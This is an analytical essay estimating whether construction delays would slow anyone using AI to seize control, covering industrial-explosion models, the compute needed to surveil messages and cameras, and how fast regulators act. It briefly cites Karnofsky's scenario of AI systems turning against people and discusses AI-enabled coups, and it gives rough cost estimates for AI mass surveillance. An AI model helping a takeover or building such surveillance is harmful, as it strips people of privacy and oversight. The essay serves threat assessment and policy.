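Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate from past cost trends that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In the final stage, which is much more speculative, tiny machines would build things atom by atom and might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons with animals weak evidence on their own, and argues that researchers should work out how hard each technology would be to build.

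### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder does more of that detailed work in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series published in 2026. He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and other tables that show how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself, assuming that robots and AI do all the work with today's production methods.

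An economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how this works. Suppose that:

- making $1 of machines uses up $0.40 of steel;
- making $1 of steel a year takes $1.50 worth of machines;
- making $1 of machines a year takes $0.40 worth of machines.

A hypothetical economy has $100 million of machines, with $60 million in steel mills and $40 million in machine factories. The mills make $40 million of steel a year, exactly what the machine factories need to make $100 million of machines. The economy's stock of machines therefore doubles to $200 million in a year. If a tenth of the original machines wore out during that year, the stock would grow by 90% and double in about 13 months.

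If $90 million of the machines were in the mills and only $10 million in the machine factories, the factories could make just $25 million of machines a year, and most of the mills would stand idle. The stock of machines would grow by 25% in the first year and, if all the new machines went into making machines, by 70% in the second. The American economy has the same problem. Construction and machinery account for about 6% of its output, but would make up about 37% in the mix that grows fastest.

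With all 398 industries and factories running around the clock, Binder's doubling time lengthens as he adds costs:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 12 months |
| New buildings take about a year to construct | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

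Labour costs make little difference because robots and computing would be a small share of the economy. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there are no workers to staff extra factories.

Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent. Both calculations compare the value of existing equipment with how much new equipment it can make in a year, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their methods. Both also assume complete automation. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder pointed out that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

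Economists had already argued that AI could cause explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review for Epoch AI, defines this as growth of at least 30% a year, which would double world output in about 2.6 years. In most growth models, the workforce limits output because investment can't produce more people. If investment could produce AI workers, that limit would disappear, and each increase in output could pay for a larger workforce.

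They calculate that the computing hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves about a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have, and delays of a few years in investment barely change the result. They weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of energy and land, and people's preference for goods made by humans. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but that estimate is little help in judging whether explosive growth would come within five years of much stronger AI.

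### Steps that cannot be hurried

Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Furnace linings must cure, and engineers run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with time. Binder accepts that such steps set a minimum construction time, and his model shows why they matter more as growth speeds up. In a single industry that reinvests everything, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *κ*e^(−*gL*), where *κ* is the value of new equipment that each dollar of existing equipment makes in a year, and *L* is the delay in years before the new equipment works.

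| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time if *κ* = 0.8 | Doubling time if *κ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |
| 4 years | 31 months | 13 months |

Making equipment ten times as productive cuts the economy's doubling time to a tenth if there is no construction delay, but by only a little more than half if the delay is four years. An economy made up entirely of things as slow to build as chip fabs would therefore gain much less from AI and robots.

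Binder replies that most delays are much shorter than published lead times suggest. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because of the queue. He also assumes that AI would cut the time needed to make most goods to about a third, including the three months a wafer spends in a fab. Some of that reduction is plausible because wafers spend much of the time waiting for a free machine, but shortening those waits requires spare machines.

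Binder's assumptions would shorten a fab's lead time considerably but still leave a long wait. Under full state authority, a fab would still take 39 to 51 months, with 13 for construction and 26 to 38 for tool installation, qualification and the yield ramp. If AI made those last three steps three times faster, the fab would reach full output in about 22 to 26 months.

The Samsung engineer expects much less. Thousands of steps interact in ways nobody can fully simulate, so a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults show up only when a fab is running a thousand wafers a day. AI can analyse each run faster and choose better experiments, which may reduce the number of runs, but each run still takes months.

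### Scarce machines and the first robots

Even if fabs learned faster, they would still need EUV lithography machines. According to the Samsung engineer, ASML takes four to five months to assemble one, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. ASML's specialised suppliers, such as those who grind the optics, would also have to expand. The engineer estimates that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, annual growth in leading-edge chip capacity would rise only from 14% to 17% or 18% over two or three years. After three years, capacity would be about 60% to 65% larger instead of 48%.

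The estimate, which the engineer calls a guess, covers all leading-edge chips, not only those for AI. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Binder's tables can't answer the question, because they group products into broad industries and count a dollar of EUV machinery the same as a dollar of simpler chipmaking equipment.

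Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make a broader version of this objection, arguing that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back everything else. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before more people were needed. This argument applies to tasks limited by a shortage of workers, but not to a test that takes three months regardless of how many people work on it.

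Regulation could hold back robots even where the technology works. Binder thinks it would slow growth without stopping it, because profits would draw builders to whichever state or country allowed them. Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt governments could coordinate long enough to stop growth. A ruler seeking control would write the local rules, so regulation would mostly delay everyone else.

Robots can't speed up construction until enough of them have been built. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current output of roughly 17,000. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up*, suggests converting car factories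 to make robots, much as they switched to weapons in the Second World War. Carmakers use about 135 billion kilograms of material a year. Half of that would be enough for more than 800 million robots weighing 80 kilograms each, provided enough gears were also made.

### How long a small start takes

If automated factories started at a small fraction *s* of the size of today's industry and doubled every year, they would need log₂(1/*s*) years to match it. If they started at a thousandth, that would take about ten years.

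| Starting size, as a share of today's industry | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years |

Factories that started at a thousandth of the size of today's industry and doubled every year would catch up in about ten years. If their growth rate also doubled after every three doublings in size, which is in the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, they would catch up in about five and a half years. At the steady pace, they would still be only an eighth as large as today's industry after seven years, so outsiders could easily dismiss them until shortly before they caught up.

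In practice, investors would keep adding money from the existing economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder estimates that putting 13% of American output into automated production each year, about as much as the country now spends on buildings and equipment, would double the size of the economy in about five years. With 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. In his more detailed model, energy production doubles in four to five years and doubles again in roughly half that time. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Making that many would take 40 years at the rate the current gear supply allows.

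If these estimates are roughly right, existing industry would do most of the work on a fab or large power plant begun when much stronger AI arrived. AI could improve planning and management, and perhaps save a year on a fab, but large numbers of robots would come too late to help much. A project begun four or five years later could go much faster. Legislators could therefore count on lead times close to today's for the first few years, but not for a decade. If automated output doubled every year, a country that started two years ahead of its rivals would have four times their output.

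A ruler might not have to wait for the whole economy, since the first robots and machine tools could go straight to data centres and their power supply. In Binder's model, machinery and metal output double within months because both industries are so small today. AI developers could also keep improving their models on existing chips in the meantime, since software improves with the shortest delays and chip production probably has the longest, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

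Early preparation would also shorten the buffer. Binder notes that companies will probably have moved a good deal of the economy towards automation before AI can do everything. Any robot factory they finish by then shortens the delay that a legislature would be relying on.

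## Whether control needs new capacity

Faster construction helps only a ruler who needs new capacity. A ruler who can manage with chips that are already running does not have to wait for fabs or power plants, so long lead times give others no extra time. About 40 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the start of December 2026. The table compares that stock with rough estimates of what four forms of control would need in a country the size of the United States.

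| Form of control | Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's stock | What the ruler would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everyone's messages | 2,300 to 230,000 | 0.006% to 0.6% | Nothing |
| Doing the office work of two million officials | 25,000 to 1.6 million | 0.06% to 4% | Nothing |
| Watching 100 million cameras | 20,000 to 20 million | 0.05% to 50% | Links to private cameras |
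| Policing or fighting with drones and robots | Few | Small | Factories for the machines |

### Messages and office work

A state that wants to read its citizens' messages may already have them, or can often buy or demand them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), says that American constitutional limits on searches do not cover data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. He overstates this a little, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant for long records of a phone's location. But agencies can buy a good deal of data in bulk, and until now they have lacked the staff to read it.

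A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the 342 million people in the United States sends 3,000 tokens of messages a day, a little over 2,000 words. Together they would send about a trillion tokens a day. Patel puts the price of a good open model, one that anybody can download and run, at 10 cents per million tokens. Reading all of these messages at that price would cost about $100,000 a day, or $37 million a year.

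OpenAI's spending gives a rough way to convert that $37 million into chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its capacity averaged a million, each H100-equivalent cost about $16,000 for the year. At that rate, $37 million pays for about 2,300 of them. A ruler who wanted to process ten times as much text with a model ten times as expensive would need about 230,000, or three-quarters of Colossus 1. Encryption would keep many messages out of reach no matter how many chips the ruler had.

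Office work takes more computing, because an agent has to read files, make decisions and write replies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, work out how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. This gives 30 million to 170 million agents on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

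An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so about 480,000 agents could match the hours of two million officials. If the chips in Li and Bye's estimate amount to roughly 100 million H100-equivalents, as current growth suggests, each agent running on a leading model needs 0.6 to 3.3 of them. Matching the hours of the whole civil service would then take 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 25,000 with the DeepSeek model.

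AI systems that could work as many hours as the officials would not necessarily do the work as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A ministry that only needs to sort applications by fixed rules could accept a lower standard, and it could keep a few officials to handle difficult cases.

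### Watching a country's cameras

Live video holds far more data than text. In March 2026, Patel estimated the cost of using AI to process footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame per camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and the same price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would produce about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, at a cost of $315. The total for all the cameras would be about $32 billion a year.

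At $16,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, $32 billion pays for about two million, which is roughly 5% of the world's stock, or a little less than two data centres the size of Colossus 2. Anthropic was spending more than $32 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, so one large company could afford the camera scheme, and a rich state could afford it more easily.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions:

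| Change to Patel's assumptions | Yearly cost | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the frames from a tenth of the cameras | $0.3 billion | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| A tenth of the frames | $3.2 billion | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| None | $32 billion | 2 million | 5% |
| One frame a second | $320 billion | 20 million | 50% |
| One frame a second and a model ten times as expensive | $3.2 trillion | 200 million | 500% |

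The designs in the lower rows would require new construction, while those in the upper rows would use very little capacity. A sensible design would probably fall near the top, because most cameras film an empty corridor or a parked car for most of the day, and a simple motion detector inside the camera could discard those frames before a large model processed them. One frame every ten seconds would miss two people passing an envelope, but a government could watch a few thousand important places at a higher rate and the rest at a lower one.

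It could also search footage only when it had a question. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), Schneier, a security researcher, quotes an official from a European country that already runs AI video analysis on its cities. The official says it can "look for behaviour, not objects". Schneier finds it notable that officials can now ask about the footage in ordinary language. At Patel's prices, searching a full day of footage from 1,000 cameras for one person's movements would cost about $860.

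Patel's estimate leaves out some costs. If the model wrote a 50-token note on each frame, and writing a token cost four times as much as reading one, the bill would rise by a fifth. Matching the same face or car across many cameras would add more. Sending the images is a smaller problem. If each of 100 million cameras sent a compressed 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds, the traffic would come to about eight terabits a second, a small part of a large country's internet traffic.

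Access to the footage is harder to get, because many of the 100 million cameras belong to shops and homeowners, and some store their recordings only on site. Connecting them would take new laws, a lot of installation work or the cooperation of the companies that store doorbell and shop footage. This is a physical delay, but quite different from the time needed to build fabs and power plants. A government that already runs its cities' cameras has mostly overcome it.

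A small country needs much less. With the same number of cameras per person, a state of ten million people would have about 2.9 million cameras. Patel's method puts the yearly cost at about $0.9 billion and the computing need at 58,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Huawei has running at Horinger.

### Machines that can use force

Armed robots and drones each need little computing power, but they have to be manufactured. Humanoid robots are still rare, with roughly 17,000 made a year. Small drones are much easier to produce. Ukraine made few of them before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and well over a million in 2024, using imported motors, cameras and electronics. A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers with armed drones might therefore have to wait perhaps two or three years, or less if existing factories could switch to making them.

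A ruler may not need machines to replace the police, because existing officers can act on what AI finds. If software reads people's messages and identifies the strike organisers, a few hundred officers can arrest them. The machines matter if the officers might refuse. Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who would not shoot at the crowds in November 1989. However many chips a regime has, it runs that risk until it has built enough machines to replace the people who carry out its orders.

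### Copies of a model on the chips that trained it

The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it after training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated how many in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He was worried that AI systems might turn against people, but the number of copies is the same if they obey a ruler.

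Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Karnofsky drew on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how much computing human-level AI might take. He assumed that an AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

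Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Using his estimate of the compute needed to run one copy, that much compute would run about 160,000 copies for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 630,000 copies at once.

Counting chips gives a similar number. Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok 4, has 300,000 H100-equivalents. Using Li and Bye's figures, these could run between 90,000 and 500,000 agents on the most capable models. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed per agent is about a twentieth of an H100's peak rate, which is close to what DeepSeek V4 Pro needs, but the most capable models need more than ten times as much.

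*Counting AGIs* quotes an earlier estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing ten words a second. The numbers for Grok 4 are in the same range, although it took far more compute to train. Newer models also need more compute to run, so the number of copies has not risen nearly as fast as the size of training runs.

AI could still reach Karnofsky's scale before long. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come around the spring of 2030, six years earlier than Karnofsky assumed, though a chip shortage may well slow it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast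 as a person. He knows more than most people about what Anthropic's next clusters can do, but he also has an interest in investors believing his forecast.

When training ends, a developer also still has the chips it used, so it doesn't need to order any. Using them all for control would postpone its next model and some of its experiments, which a company would find painful but a ruler might not.

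### The same work for less money

Control also needs fewer chips each year, because models that can do a given job keep getting cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

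The rate was slowest on games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. It also slowed with time. The cost of matching a score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Describing what is in a picture is not a new ability, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to how fast the cost of monitoring camera footage will fall.

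Other measurements give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models to track the price of a constant level of ability. The index fell by 0.73 log points over a year, roughly a halving. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the rate changed by 0.49 log points a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how one measures ability.

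Applied to Patel's $32 billion, the different rates give very different bills:

| Rate of decline | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye's average) | $2.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, for older abilities) | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | $15 billion | $7 billion |

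Even at Zhu's rate, the scheme would cost less than a quarter as much after two years. A legislature that relied on the expense of surveillance as a safeguard would have little protection left by the time a new power plant opened.

For an actor that has to use the chips it already holds, however, the number of chips needed falls more slowly than the price, because some of the price drop comes from newer chips and thinner profit margins. Such an actor's gain would be closer to the 80,000 Hours estimate that a given set of chips can run more than three times as many models each year. At threefold a year, Patel's scheme would need about 700,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 200,000 after two.

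### Software progress on fixed hardware

If AI took over AI research, these gains might speed up or fade out, depending on how much each doubling of research improves the software. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, because the same chips can run more of them, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take.

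| Effect of doubling all the research done so far | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises 1.6-fold | 35% longer than the last | 40 months |
| Efficiency rises 2-fold | As long as the last | 20 months |
| Efficiency rises 2.8-fold | 21% less time than the last | 13 months |

The optimistic row depends on research needing only researchers, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing one fixed cluster might spend much of their time waiting for results. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and good researchers waste fewer experiments, so a fixed cluster doesn't put a hard limit on research. Nobody has measured well how much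 it would limit research.

Current evidence supports the sceptics. Epoch AI used a new benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether leading models can automate AI research, and concluded "not yet". Ramez Naam doubts, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that many agents working in parallel would bring a dramatic rise in ability. He had argued a month earlier that AI improving itself was unlikely to cause a sudden jump soon.

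Their doubts matter less for surveillance than for research. A hundred thousand agents may get in one another's way when designing one new algorithm, but they can read a hundred thousand people's messages without coordinating. A ruler who only wants to watch the population therefore doesn't need the software explosion that the two sides disagree about, though one who wants new weapons or an advantage over other states' AI does.

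### Taking chips from other work

A government or company can also gain capacity by reassigning existing chips from commercial work. A cloud company can stop one customer's programs and start another's on the same machines. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was reportedly on course to double its spending on computing in a single quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Its lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 was to cost up to $15 billion a year.

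A large amount of existing computing capacity could be redirected to control. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. Together they used about 6 million, probably less than half of the capacity running worldwide. The rest ran other companies' models, image and biology programs, and the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. Meta had bought about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Patel's camera scheme needs, and used a large share of them for recommendations.

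OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government that wanted their computing capacity could go directly to the cloud companies that rent it to them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers who could use AI to seize power, mainly heads of government, military leaders and the people who run the leading AI companies. In the past, anyone seizing power needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, and the paper argues that AI able to do their work would remove that need. The danger is greatest where a few people decide whom the systems obey, or have access to AI abilities that nobody else can use. Both conditions depend on who controls existing systems, so construction delays do not prevent either.

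A company can refuse to take part. Anthropic's contract with the American defence department barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that choose and kill targets without human oversight. According to the Hoover Institution, the department accepted those terms in the summer of 2025, when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million. The department later demanded that Anthropic drop them, threatened to use the Defense Production Act and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the declaration by two votes to one (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

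Dwarkesh notes that Washington has other ways to put pressure on a company, including power permits, antitrust cases and its contracts with the cloud providers. He also thinks a company's refusal would delay a government only briefly. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government whose supplier refused could download an open model and run it on ordinary rented chips. Today's open models are probably good enough to read messages or describe pictures.

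### Errors, staff and secrecy

There is a fair case that control would need new capacity, because better models use more computing. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, which has cancelled out the fall in the price per token. This would mostly not affect the camera scheme, since describing a single frame takes no long reasoning, but it would affect investigations of a suspect's whole life. If the opposition also used AI to disguise its messages or plant false leads, the government would have to keep moving to stronger and more expensive models.

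It would also compete with everyone else for them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects the price of the most capable models to rise while ordinary users move to smaller ones. But it expects small models to match today's best ones quickly. A ruler's routine surveillance needs also grow much more slowly than commercial demand.

False alarms are another obstacle. Patel's 100 million cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, officers would receive 864,000 a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At one false alarm in 10,000 frames, it would take 900,000 people, roughly as many as all the police in the country.

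A second model could check the alarms first. If it read 2,000 tokens per alarm at $5 per million tokens, the extra cost would be about $315 million a year even at the higher error rate, or 1% of the original bill. Staffing therefore limits a poorly designed system much more than a well-designed one, although people would still have to make the arrests.

The ruler must trust the staff and the software. Engineers who run a data centre can leak documents, slow the work or resign, and replacing them takes time. A ruler who did not train the model cannot be sure whose instructions it would follow in a crisis. Patel thinks AI systems should have a robust moral sense of their own so that they might refuse an order, as the border guards did. He admits that a government would see this as a defect.

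Redirecting chips on a large scale is costly and hard to hide. OpenAI had fewer than two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its roughly one billion users would notice if it lost them. Chip rents would move too. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of the 30% rise in rents in early 2026. Anyone watching that market could see a government take 5% of the world's supply within weeks, even without an announcement.

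Renting the 2,300 H100-equivalents needed to read a country's messages would not affect prices. A government could do it under an ordinary contract, and the best American precedent suggests it could keep the purpose secret. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, under secret court approval, by arguing that all of them were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The public learned the details in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents.

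## What institutions could do with the time

Six days after newspapers published Snowden's first leak in June 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the National Security Agency's phone records programme. A judge dismissed the case that December. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection was unlawful, and Congress restricted it a month later. The agency stopped in November, two and a half years after the leak. By then it had collected records under court orders for more than nine years, the first seven without the public knowing.

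A construction delay likewise helps only if outsiders notice the project and act before it is finished.

### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 63 months after it proposed the Act. By comparison, a newcomer who ordered ten gigawatts of computing from new fabs would need about 54 months to get it.

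American regulators can move faster. FERC sent its orders on large loads to the regional grid operators eight months after the energy secretary asked it to act. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that a full national rule would have taken two to five years. The orders only started the work, though, and PJM, one of the grid operators, may not have approved rules in place before March 2027.

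The table compares these processes with the growth of the world's AI chips. The last column assumes that the stock of chips in use keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a rate that may well not last five years.

| Process | Duration | Growth in the world's AI chips over such a period |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court ruling on Truman's steel seizure, 1952 | 55 days | 15% |
| FERC's orders on large loads | 8 months | 1.8-fold |
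| Appeals court ruling on phone records | 23 months | Nearly 6-fold |
| Full FERC rule | 2–5 years (American Action Forum) | 6- to 98-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to fines | 63 months | About 125-fold |

A newcomer building one gigawatt of capacity needs about 27 months, so the phone records ruling would have come just in time and the AI Act about three years too late. An actor who rents existing chips needs only days, so even the steel ruling would have come too late.

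Governors acted fastest in 2026. New York's legislature passed a bill to pause large data centres, but Governor Kathy Hochul's office said it needed more work. In July she signed an executive order that took effect at once (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections for data centres on 3 August, while the legislature was out of session. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the state's utility regulator to ask for wider powers over the industry when the legislature next meets, in January 2027.

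The speed of governors is less reassuring than it looks, because heads of government are also among the people most likely to use AI to take control. A court stopped President Truman's steel seizure within two months, but he had announced it on national radio, whereas nobody had announced the phone records programme.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Using satellite images and other records, Epoch AI tracked about 46% of the world's AI computing in November 2026, up from about 15% a year earlier.

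Paperwork such as grid connection requests can give earlier warning of new data centres than photographs can. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York State's grid, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW in summer. The state had few very large data centres at the time, so the requests revealed developers' plans years before there was anything to photograph. Turbine makers also publish order totals, though these don't show which customers want the power for AI.

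Developers can obscure a data centre application with a vague description such as "light industrial". Officials in Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, have published tips for recognising these applications, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026) in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which some states have begun to restrict.

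Institutions can learn little about who will use buildings and chips by counting them, even accurately. OpenAI planned to expand its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took a neighbouring 900 MW site with the same builder, Epoch AI reports. A satellite image of the finished halls could not show which company's models were running in them, or whether the models were writing software or reading private messages.

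Small users are even harder to spot. The 2,300 H100-equivalents that could read every American's messages draw roughly 3 megawatts, but New York's order applies only to data centres of 50 megawatts or more. A data centre just under that threshold could hold about 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough to read those messages about 20 times over.

### Permits and local votes

Most of the recent resistance to data centres has come from towns and counties, which control land use. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most American states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

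The resistance has stopped projects worth a great deal of money:

- In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*.
- In the second quarter it blocked or delayed 45 worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- In the third quarter it stopped 16 altogether, worth $64 billion, against seven a year earlier.

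The third-quarter figures come from another firm, Relae, and leave out delays. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally refused seven of those 16 projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion a gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for about 2 GW. If the developers' figures leave out the chips, which make up about two-thirds of the cost, the lost capacity could be 6 or 7 GW.

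Some of these developers will build elsewhere, but others may not have to. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a Stargate site. The developer sued, the township settled the next month, and construction began before the end of the year.

Many pauses also come too early or too late to stop a specific project. Boise, Idaho, approved a pause on "mega data centers" in November 2026 although it had received no applications for one. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned them until 2031, also without a proposal (Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*). The Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day one on 20 October, when the largest AI data centre in the world was already running in the city.

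New York's order covers the whole state for up to a year, but it has gaps. It stops state officials from reviewing environmental permit applications that were incomplete on 14 July, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Local permits can still go ahead, and the order exempts data centres used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. Maine's legislature passed a similar pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

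### Grid approval

Abbott's order covered far more capacity than any local ban. It required the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre in its connection process before approving any more, and to refuse any that did not cooperate. ERCOT counted 250 to 300 projects, and the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is more than twice the capacity of all 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, although many of the Texan projects would never have opened anyway.

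The audit is also one of the few measures that cover who is behind a project. According to Linklaters, developers must give information on ownership, public subsidies, water and whether they will rely on the grid. A regulator could use the same questions to find out whether a security agency, or a company working for one, had ordered a building.

According to Techstrong IT, the order does not apply to builders with their own generators, which would include the 2 GW Stargate campus in Shackelford County. Data centres already operating are also exempt. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, so the order added months rather than years for most projects (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

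### Chip exports

An exporting country can slow construction abroad even though it doesn't control permits there. The Dutch refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to China is the most effective example so far. American controls on AI chips have been easier to get around, because a Chinese company can rent the chips in a third country instead of importing them.

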